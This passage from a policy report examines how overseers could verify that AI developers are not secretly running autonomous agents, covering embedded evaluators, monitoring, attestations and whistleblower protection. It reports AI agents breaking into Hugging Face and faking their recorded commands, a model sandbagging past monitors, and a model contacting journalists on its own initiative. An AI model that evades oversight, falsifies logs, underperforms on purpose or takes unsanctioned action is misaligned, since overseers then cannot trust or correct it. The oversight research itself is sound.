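METR has instead published several studies of single companies, including a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the Anthropic study, examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though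 different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

This arrangement partly solved the redaction problem. METR could now say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid revealing confidential information to other AI developers. Readers therefore knew this evidence was missing but still couldn't judge it for themselves.

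METR's team also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Evaluators with that kind of access might be able to look for agents without waiting for the company to describe them.

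## Outside evaluators working on site at OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices with roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, but the terms were much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

### From a pledge to four agreements

By the time outsiders test a finished model, the company may already have used it internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model with unintended goals could do serious harm in that period, for instance by corrupting its successor. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers.

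OpenAI's contracts used to require testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and to keep the contract terms and any output from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these contracts.

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI and others, reports that he offered them desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12 by promising evaluators "employee-like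 access" too.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions for a credible assessment. Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles for assessors. These include time to address findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

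A White House accord followed on September 29, with December deadlines for hiring auditors. The accord differs from Altman's pledge because a developer could hire an auditor on time and still show that auditor very little. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and suspects the company is backing away from it.

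Anthropic acted sooner, giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access in October. Charnock and colleagues describe the September statements by Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft only as general support.

### What the OpenAI agreements allow

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. All four will study OpenAI's models or the safeguards around them:

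| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI will open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
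| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs | The internal workings of models |

OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR study, which would test OpenAI's monitoring of agents.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks, starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail and says the lab intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

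The assessors can choose what to examine within limits agreed with OpenAI. METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. GovAI's Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant such requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, but Transluce does not say that OpenAI has agreed to do this. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

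If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings. This is an advantage over a report that only the safety team sees, although the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment.

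Transluce has editorial control over its public report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an evaluator learns on site. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, such as security and individual privacy, and would set a time limit on the process. Apollo Research's terms are somewhat closer to this, since OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. An assessor bound by the 2025 contract terms would have needed permission to do so.

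Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one of them.

Goodfire is the least like an inspector. It studies what happens inside models, and will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The Evaluator Forum's conditions would exclude an evaluator that does other significant business with the developer. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI; OpenAI covers only its computing, equipment and workspace.

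### The argument over employee-like access

Transluce concedes the critics' main factual point by describing its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can talk to. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

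Von Arx argues that employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, before the company fired him and two other safety staff. He wrote that embedded auditing can work only if the auditors have the same access as employees and aren't simply "hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

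OpenAI replies that it gives each assessor the access its assessment needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said this includes some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

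AI companies have strong reasons to be cautious about letting evaluators work on site. Evaluators can overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their assignment, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and could later take what they learned to a competitor. Their notes could also end up in court. A US judge once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily takes on risks that a competitor can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues would manage these risks with company-owned devices, logs of what evaluators do, and waiting periods before evaluators could join a competitor.

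Limiting access to what each assessment needs seems reasonable for the studies OpenAI has agreed to. Someone checking whether a test measures deception has little need to read the sales team's messages. But the same limit would be a poor fit for a search for undeclared agents, because an inspector can't tell in advance which team is hiding one.

OpenAI's point about standards is weaker, since the GovAI paper and the Evaluator Forum's letter had both appeared two months earlier. But these are proposals, and nobody had tried most of what they recommend. For example, according to the GovAI paper, there was no known previous assessment of the security controls and permissions that confine internal agents. Mowshowitz insists that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the programme because the company let these organisations in voluntarily.

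### Testing whether models have attempted subversion

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. It will test four claims about OpenAI's models, none of which it has endorsed: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research uses "subversion" to mean undermining the measures that keep a model, or its successors, aligned and under control.

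The claim about internal use is that something has never happened anywhere inside the company. To support it, evaluators would need a fairly complete record of internal use that long-running agents could not alter. Such a record is not guaranteed. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had used techniques for faking their recorded commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

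The evaluators would also need to recognise subversion when they saw it. Suppose OpenAI has records of a million internal sessions, and Apollo Research reads 3,000 of them at random without finding any subversion. If one session in 1,000 involved an attempt, the chance that the sample contained none would be about 5% (0.999^3000). The evaluators could therefore be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, but there could still be almost 1,000 attempts in the full set of records.

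This calculation assumes that a reader never overlooks an attempt. Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the model's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. At those rates, finding no attempts in the same sample would be compatible with about 1,250 attempts across all the sessions if the reasoning was available, or 1,900 if it was not. Software could read all million sessions, but at an 80% catch rate it would still have a one in five chance of missing a single attempt.

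The other three claims can make up for some of this uncertainty. An undetected attempt is less likely if training gave the model no reason to subvert its controls and determined testers could not provoke it into trying. The claim about detectable reasoning is more important, because a clean record means little if a model can hide its plans. There is some reason to doubt that claim, since OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately do badly on tests in ways that evaded even monitors designed to catch this.

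Apollo Research could at best conclude that attempts are rare and that it found none. It could refute the claim with one clear example if it got the right records. OpenAI has listed the access it will give for the first of two stages. The claim about internal use belongs to the second of two planned reports, so if the stages follow the order of the reports, the list may not cover the internal records that matter most for that claim.

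A claim that no agents run at all would be harder to test, mainly because evaluators checking a tool-only rule would be investigating the company, which also approves them and holds the records. When Apollo Research looks for subversion, it is investigating the model. OpenAI has good reasons to want to know if a model is working against it, even if it might prefer not to publish the result.

Evaluators would also have no obvious set of records to sample. OpenAI runs agents openly, so it can give evaluators a large set of recorded sessions and let them estimate how many involve subversion. A company that says it has no agents would have no agent sessions to hand over. It would also have no agent-monitoring software, and so no alerts, whether or not it was telling the truth. Evaluators would have to search everything the company's computers had done for signs of agents.

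The supporting arguments would disappear too, because tests of a model say nothing about whether the company chooses to run it as an agent.

Claims about agents are in one respect easier to judge than claims about subversion. Evaluators may disagree about whether something was subversion, because they have to interpret what a model was trying to do. Whether an agent ran autonomously is mostly a matter of fact, since it depends on whether a person approved each step. Inspectors who found a chain of 300 commands issued overnight from an empty office would have little reason to disagree about what had happened.

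### An inspector who could look for undeclared agents

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them, what they publish and who they can take serious concerns to. They had in mind companies that openly run agents, but they suggest that evaluators could also check future limits on "the internal use of AI to accelerate AI development". A tool-only rule would be an extreme limit of this kind, and an inspector enforcing it would need to answer several of the seven questions differently.

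Under GovAI's proposal, evaluators would examine how agents are monitored and restricted and how well models are aligned. To look for undeclared agents, an inspector would have to search the whole network. The search could begin with every machine that holds a model's weights or can send requests to any model, including a competitor's. The inspector would collect the raw request logs from those machines, pick out long chains of requests and ask for the record of who approved each step. A separate search of the company's code and scheduled jobs could find the short programs that keep agents running. Payments to AI and cloud companies might point to agents running elsewhere.

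That would go well beyond either set of proposals. Both would give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, but those staff may have no reason to look at the finance team's computers. GovAI's proposals also suggest keeping evaluators physically away from operations unrelated to their assessment. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets in most assessments, but a company hiding agents could run them in the areas evaluators can't enter. The AI Evaluator Forum makes an exception to protect customers' sensitive data, so a developer could also hide its agents by running them through an account that looked like a customer's. An inspector could check who owns each account without reading its contents, which would respect customers' privacy.

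All of the OpenAI pilots are much narrower than a search of this kind. Each assessor examines an agreed subject, and OpenAI gives access to the records it considers relevant. OpenAI has never claimed that it runs no agents, so this narrowness isn't a fault in the pilots.

The inspector would also have to choose which computers to examine. If a developer had 5,000 computers and 50 of them ran agents, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. If the developer picked the 300, it could leave out all 50. If only one computer ran agents, a random sample of 300 would include it only 6% of the time. The inspector would therefore need automated searches of every machine, with random checks by hand to make sure the searches worked.

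In the pilots, OpenAI chooses much of what the evaluators examine. Transluce gets "select" evaluations and a "handful" of models, while Apollo Research gets "selected" models and saved versions from training. METR's freedom to decide what to examine comes closest to what an inspector would need, but OpenAI's agreement limits this freedom to a single training run. Evaluators can still learn a lot about alignment from well-chosen material, but material the company chose is very weak evidence that it is not running autonomous agents internally.

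Unannounced access matters more for agents than for most of what GovAI discusses. GovAI notes that surprise visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, food hygiene and drug manufacturing, but thinks they may add little where a company can't easily manipulate what evaluators see. Hiding an agent is very easy, because an engineer can stop it in seconds. Transluce's starting date has been public since November 13, so a developer with something to hide could have switched off an agent well before the evaluators started.

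Surprise visits would work well against a developer that ran agents every night, but poorly against one that ran them occasionally. If a developer ran agents on one random night a month, and an inspector visited on one random night a month, the chance of the inspector visiting on a night when agents were running at least once in a year would be about one in three (1 − (29/30)^12). Otherwise, the inspector would have to find the agents in the logs afterwards.

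Continuous presence would reduce this problem, and a GovAI paper recommends it in general because companies change their internal systems so often. The paper cites the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and federal bank examiners, who stay permanently at banks with assets over $500 billion. A permanent team would also make surprise checks easier, since its members would already have security clearance and working accounts. To verify a tool-only rule, the evaluators should be able to open any system at any hour, without an appointment with the team that runs it.

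A permanent inspector may become friendly with the staff or hope for a job at the company. Researchers at GovAI suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. Shorter stays, such as Transluce's six weeks and Apollo Research's four months, carry less of this risk but leave long periods with no outside evaluator present. Even for its limited purpose, OpenAI's programme would have to become permanent to match what Amodei promised at Anthropic.

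Reading everything such a search produced would be expensive. METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 on AI analysis during their investigation at OpenAI, which covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million posts on a message board used by the agents. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A company-wide search would cover far more material, but the inspector could quickly discard most of it, such as single questions to a chatbot, because it would not contain a chain of commands.

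Inspectors could measure how well their search works by planting their own agents. This would adapt a GovAI paper's suggestion to run agent traffic through a developer's monitoring system and see whether the system detects it. One inspector would secretly start 20 agents in different parts of the company, and the rest of the team would try to find them. If they found all 20, they could be 95% confident that their search catches at least 86% of similar agents (0.05^(1/20)). The company's own engineers could probably hide an agent better than the inspectors could, so this figure would be optimistic. But it would help people interpret a search that found no other agents.

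Finally, an inspector would need to be free to report a single counterexample. Suppose a Transluce evaluator at a company under a tool-only rule found an agent running on an unreleased model and rewriting code overnight. Under terms like those of the OpenAI pilot, Transluce could not publish the finding because the model was internal-only. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee, but the public report might omit the one fact that disproved the company's claim. Apollo Research has announced no such restriction in its terms, but an evaluator who heard about the agent from an employee would still face OpenAI's rule on attestation, explained in "Employee attestations and whistleblowers".

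OpenAI's principle of allowing time to fix findings makes sense for a security hole, which is safer to close before the world hears about it. But it would also give a company time to turn off an undeclared agent and delete its logs. An inspector who discovers such an agent should therefore copy the evidence to a place where the company can't alter it before telling anyone there. Because inspections commonly forbid taking anything out of the building, the copy might have to stay on site in a sealed machine that only the overseer could open.

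The inspector would then need someone to report to. The GovAI paper recommends taking serious concerns to the board for now, and later adding a government body for cases where the board fails to act. Under a tool-only rule, the inspector would report to the overseer first, because the board would be part of the company under suspicion. Transluce's ability to report to OpenAI's committee meets the GovAI paper's standard for today's voluntary assessments, but would not be enough to enforce a law.

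Other terms would protect the inspector from pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A developer could also weaken an inspection by rejecting the people most likely to find something. OpenAI must approve each Transluce evaluator, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States can also reject individual nuclear inspectors, so a veto need not make inspections ineffective. But an overseer should publish how often a company used its veto.

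Several of these powers would be hard to get from a developer that had volunteered for inspection. GovAI's authors expect developers to resist unannounced visits and reports to government while assessments remain voluntary, and a company that agreed to both could still end the arrangement when an inspector came close to finding a violation. An inspector checking compliance with a tool-only rule would almost certainly need a legal right to enter and search.

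## Employee attestations and whistleblowers

An overseer looking for undeclared agents could also get information from the developer's employees. An engineer who starts an agent knows about it, and colleagues who use its output may know too. The overseer could require employees to sign attestations, which are statements that a fact is true, usually with a penalty if they are false. It could also give employees a safe way to report violations.

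### Who makes the statement and what they risk

A claim that a developer ran no agents last quarter carries more or less weight depending on who makes it:

| Testimony | Who gives it | Why it might be believed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company attestation | The developer, as a legal entity | The overseer can fine the company if it is false | A fine may cost less than the agents earn |
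| Executive certification | A named officer, such as the chief executive | The officer risks prison or personal wealth | The officer may not know |
| Staff statements | Everyone who could run an agent or see one | Anyone who knows has to refuse or lie | People may sign without thinking |
| Insider report | One person, unprompted | It may contain evidence the company would hide | Somebody has to take the risk |

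Whoever drafts a company's attestation that it is not running autonomous agents internally will probably ask a few managers. If those managers never asked their teams, the drafter can truthfully write "none that we are aware of" even if a team is running agents.

Signed staff statements would not rely on anyone coming forward, provided the wording were concrete. Each person could sign that they had not started, and did not know of, any AI agent run of more than ten unapproved commands in the past 90 days. An engineer who would never call a regulator might still hesitate to sign that if it were false. Refusing to sign would also give the overseer a clue without accusing anybody.

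The overseer would have to collect the statements directly, because a developer that collected them would see who had refused. The overseer should also choose the signatories from the payroll and the list of contractors. If the developer decided which staff were relevant, it could leave out the team that ran agents.

Insider reports are the only one of these four that the overseer can get without the company's cooperation.

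### How Sarbanes-Oxley gave signatures weight

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

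An executive who only had to certify something "as far as they know" would have an incentive not to ask about problems. Congress therefore made the same officers responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to bring problems to their attention. They must certify that they have recently evaluated these controls and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Many companies responded by having junior managers sign "sub-certifications" for their own departments, so that the chief executive has something to rely on.

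A similar law for agents would require the chief executive to certify that the company ran none and that it had a working system for detecting them. That system might be a regular internal version of the network search an on-site inspector would make. If an executive signed without such a system, prosecutors could prove that lie more easily than they could prove that the executive knew about one team's overnight run.

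The evidence on whether certification worked is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target, which auditors can't easily challenge. Developers might respond similarly to a tool-only rule, by having employees click "approve" on every step without reading it.

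The evidence from investors' reactions is also mixed. In the summer of 2002, US regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that the stock market barely reacted to these certifications, whereas Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives signed. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a signature. This is mildly encouraging for the use of attestations at AI developers, which are at least as opaque.

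Prosecutors lost their first big test of the certification rule in 2005, when a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of every charge, including false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. One of them, Weston Smith, had balked at certifying the accounts in 2002 and went to the authorities the following year. The signature requirement seems to have been more effective at frightening Smith than at convicting Scrushy.

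Fraud did not stop after officers had to certify their accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Researchers also cannot easily separate the effect of certification from everything else that changed in 2002, including a new regulator for auditors. Most importantly, the officers were signing accounts that auditors had already tested against invoices and bank statements. No comparable check supports an executive's certification that the company is not running autonomous agents internally, unless the overseer can inspect the logs.

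### Who would know, and how they could tell an overseer

Baker and colleagues base three of their six layers of verification on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence gathering. They consider the first two relatively simple, and whistleblower programmes ready to use, because they need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Whistleblower programmes would work better or worse depending on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are, and interviews depending on how well those accomplices can lie. Intelligence gathering might not need the cooperation of the party being monitored, but outsiders would have trouble checking its results.

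Many people would have to know about a very large project, but an engineer who runs one agent overnight may tell nobody. If a whole team relied on agents all year, the people who knew would include the engineers, those who review their code, the administrators who give the agents accounts and permissions, and the finance staff who pay for any outside service. Managers in neighbouring teams might also wonder how such a small team was finishing so much work.

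Interviews would work best if the inspector chose whom to see and met each person without a manager or company lawyer present. Employees can rehearse answers to general questions, so an inspector could instead pick a month-old change to the company's code and ask both its nominal author and its reviewer how it came about. Baker and colleagues expect violations to show up through inconsistencies between accounts like these. They also mention that improved lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

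Routine interviews also hide an informant's identity. If an inspector interviews 100 randomly chosen employees every quarter and later finds an autonomous agent, the company can't tell which of them reported it, or whether any did.

A protected channel would let staff contact the overseer at other times. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping these reports narrow and non-public, which would protect trade secrets and might make employees more willing to come forward. The employee would only need to give enough detail to locate the violation, such as a machine, a date and an account name. The inspector could then copy the relevant logs during an ordinary visit, along with many irrelevant ones to avoid exposing the employee.

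A whistleblower who reports a treaty violation might be exposing their own government, which could imprison them or threaten their family. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. Employees of an American developer under American law mostly have to fear retaliation from their employer instead.

### The chance that somebody reports

If n people know about a violation, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 200 informed people give an 87% chance and 20 give 18%. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

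| Chance that each person reports | 5 people know | 20 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

An overseer can use the same figures to judge how strongly a lack of reports suggests that a company is not running agents. Suppose the overseer starts from even odds. If nobody has reported any agents, its confidence that there are none should rise to 88% if 200 people would know about them (1 / (1 + 0.134)), but only to 55% if 20 people would know (1 / (1 + 0.818)).

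Nobody has measured p for AI companies, and 1% may be far too high. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used exposed conspiracies, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, to estimate a rate of about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 200 people would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing a report in a year. His estimate is probably too low for this purpose, because it assumes that all of an organisation's staff knew the secret, and many of them can't have known it. Still, the uncertainty covers a factor of more than 1,000, so the 87% is only an illustration.

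The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. If half of all companies had a culture in which nobody would ever report, and each person in the other half had a 2% chance of reporting, the average would still be 1%. But the chance of a report from a company where 200 people know would fall from 87% to 49%, and it could never exceed 50%, however many people knew. A developer that wanted to cheat would also choose its most loyal staff for the work.

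Each person may also wait for somebody else to report first, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. In his model, everyone gains b if at least one person reports, but anyone who reports loses c. If all n people reason the same way, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). When c is half of b, this gives 75% for two people and 50% for 200. Real employees are less calculating, and colleagues can encourage one another, but the model is a good reason not to assume that a larger group is always more likely to produce a report.

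Some people who see a violation won't recognise it. An engineer may know that a colleague "left Claude Code running" without realising that this breaks the rule, or may believe that a rubber-stamped approval satisfies it. If only a quarter of the 200 recognised the violation, the chance of a report would drop to 39%. Training could help, and so would the concrete wording suggested above for staff statements. In other cases, no employee knew what the agents were doing, as "Agent activity the developer did not know about" describes.

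The most serious problem for the future is that agents may replace the employees who could report a violation. If a project that once took 200 people took 20 people and a large number of agents, the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 18%, even though the violation was just as big. Agents might conceivably report violations themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or law enforcement when it was given evidence of serious wrongdoing and told to take initiative. But a developer hiding its agents could train them not to do this or block their access to email.

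An overseer has to expect mistaken reports. If one in 1,000 employees wrongly reported an agent each year, a company with 5,000 staff would produce about five false reports a year even if it broke no rules. A report would seldom be proof by itself, but it is a reason to inspect a particular machine.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

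Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever made the report, and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

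These protections would miss many people who might see an undeclared agent. The administrator who sets up its account, the engineer who reviews its code and the accountant who pays its bills are usually not responsible for handling critical safety incidents. Contractors aren't covered either. An agent that processes sales contracts also wouldn't normally pose a catastrophic risk.

An older and broader California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would fill part of this gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. An accountant in San Francisco who reported an agent would therefore have some protection if a legislature had enacted the tool-only rule. A developer that broke a merely voluntary commitment would not be violating the law, so there is good reason to put the rule into a statute.

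The EU protects a wider group of people. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and that directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees.

The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a violation of federal law involving AI, or a developer's failure to address a substantial danger to the public. Anyone fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to take these rights away. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

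None of these laws offers whistleblowers money, and money seems to matter a great deal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. In health care the government is often the victim, and US law lets a person who exposes a fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered. In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

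A share of a fine under SB 53 would not persuade many people at an AI company to report violations. The maximum fine is $1 million, so even a 30% share, the most the US securities regulator's reward programme pays, would be $300,000. Staff can have far more at stake. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, described an OpenAI exit agreement that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars". OpenAI later told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's equity and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.

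Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly called for protection from retaliation. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

The written rules have improved since then. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, and recognises their right to report to government agencies. It has also run an anonymous telephone and web line, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, judged the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a leading developer. When AIWI made that comparison,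 xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees judge such promises partly by what happens to their colleagues. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

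The three replied on October 8 with a four-page open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report from the same day, says they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. They denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that the way they were fired had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they used to.

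*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. On September 1, The Information published an article on concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The researchers denied leaking those concerns to the publication. They also denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

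Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, involving several violations, but it did not disclose the specifics or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. The researchers accused the company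 of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. AI companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can break the rules for handling them. But OpenAI has not shown its evidence, and if Korbak's account is accurate, a company can dismiss its own contact person for how he talked to an auditor. The researchers' fear about METR has not come true in its strongest form, since OpenAI signed up METR as one of its embedded assessors six weeks after the dismissals. However, the limits on those assessors' access are closer to what the researchers predicted.

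For an overseer, the dismissals' effect on remaining staff matters more than who was right. Wang wrote that the message to those staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. A colleague who believes her will be less likely to talk, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. If the dismissals cut each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of hearing from at least one of 200 informed people would fall from 87% to 63%.

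In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Both had worked on safety. It was unclear at the time what information they were accused of leaking.

The 2026 case points to a gap in SB 53. The Act protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and inside the company, but METR is none of these. A covered employee who told an embedded evaluator about a danger would have no protection under the Act, even though the evaluator might be the only outsider in the building. A tool-only rule that relied on evaluators would need to name them as people staff can safely report to.

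### When evaluators can publish what staff tell them

Apollo Research says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that its agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. OpenAI lists "employee discussions and attestation" among its general protocols for the embedded assessments, so the other assessors may face a similar rule.

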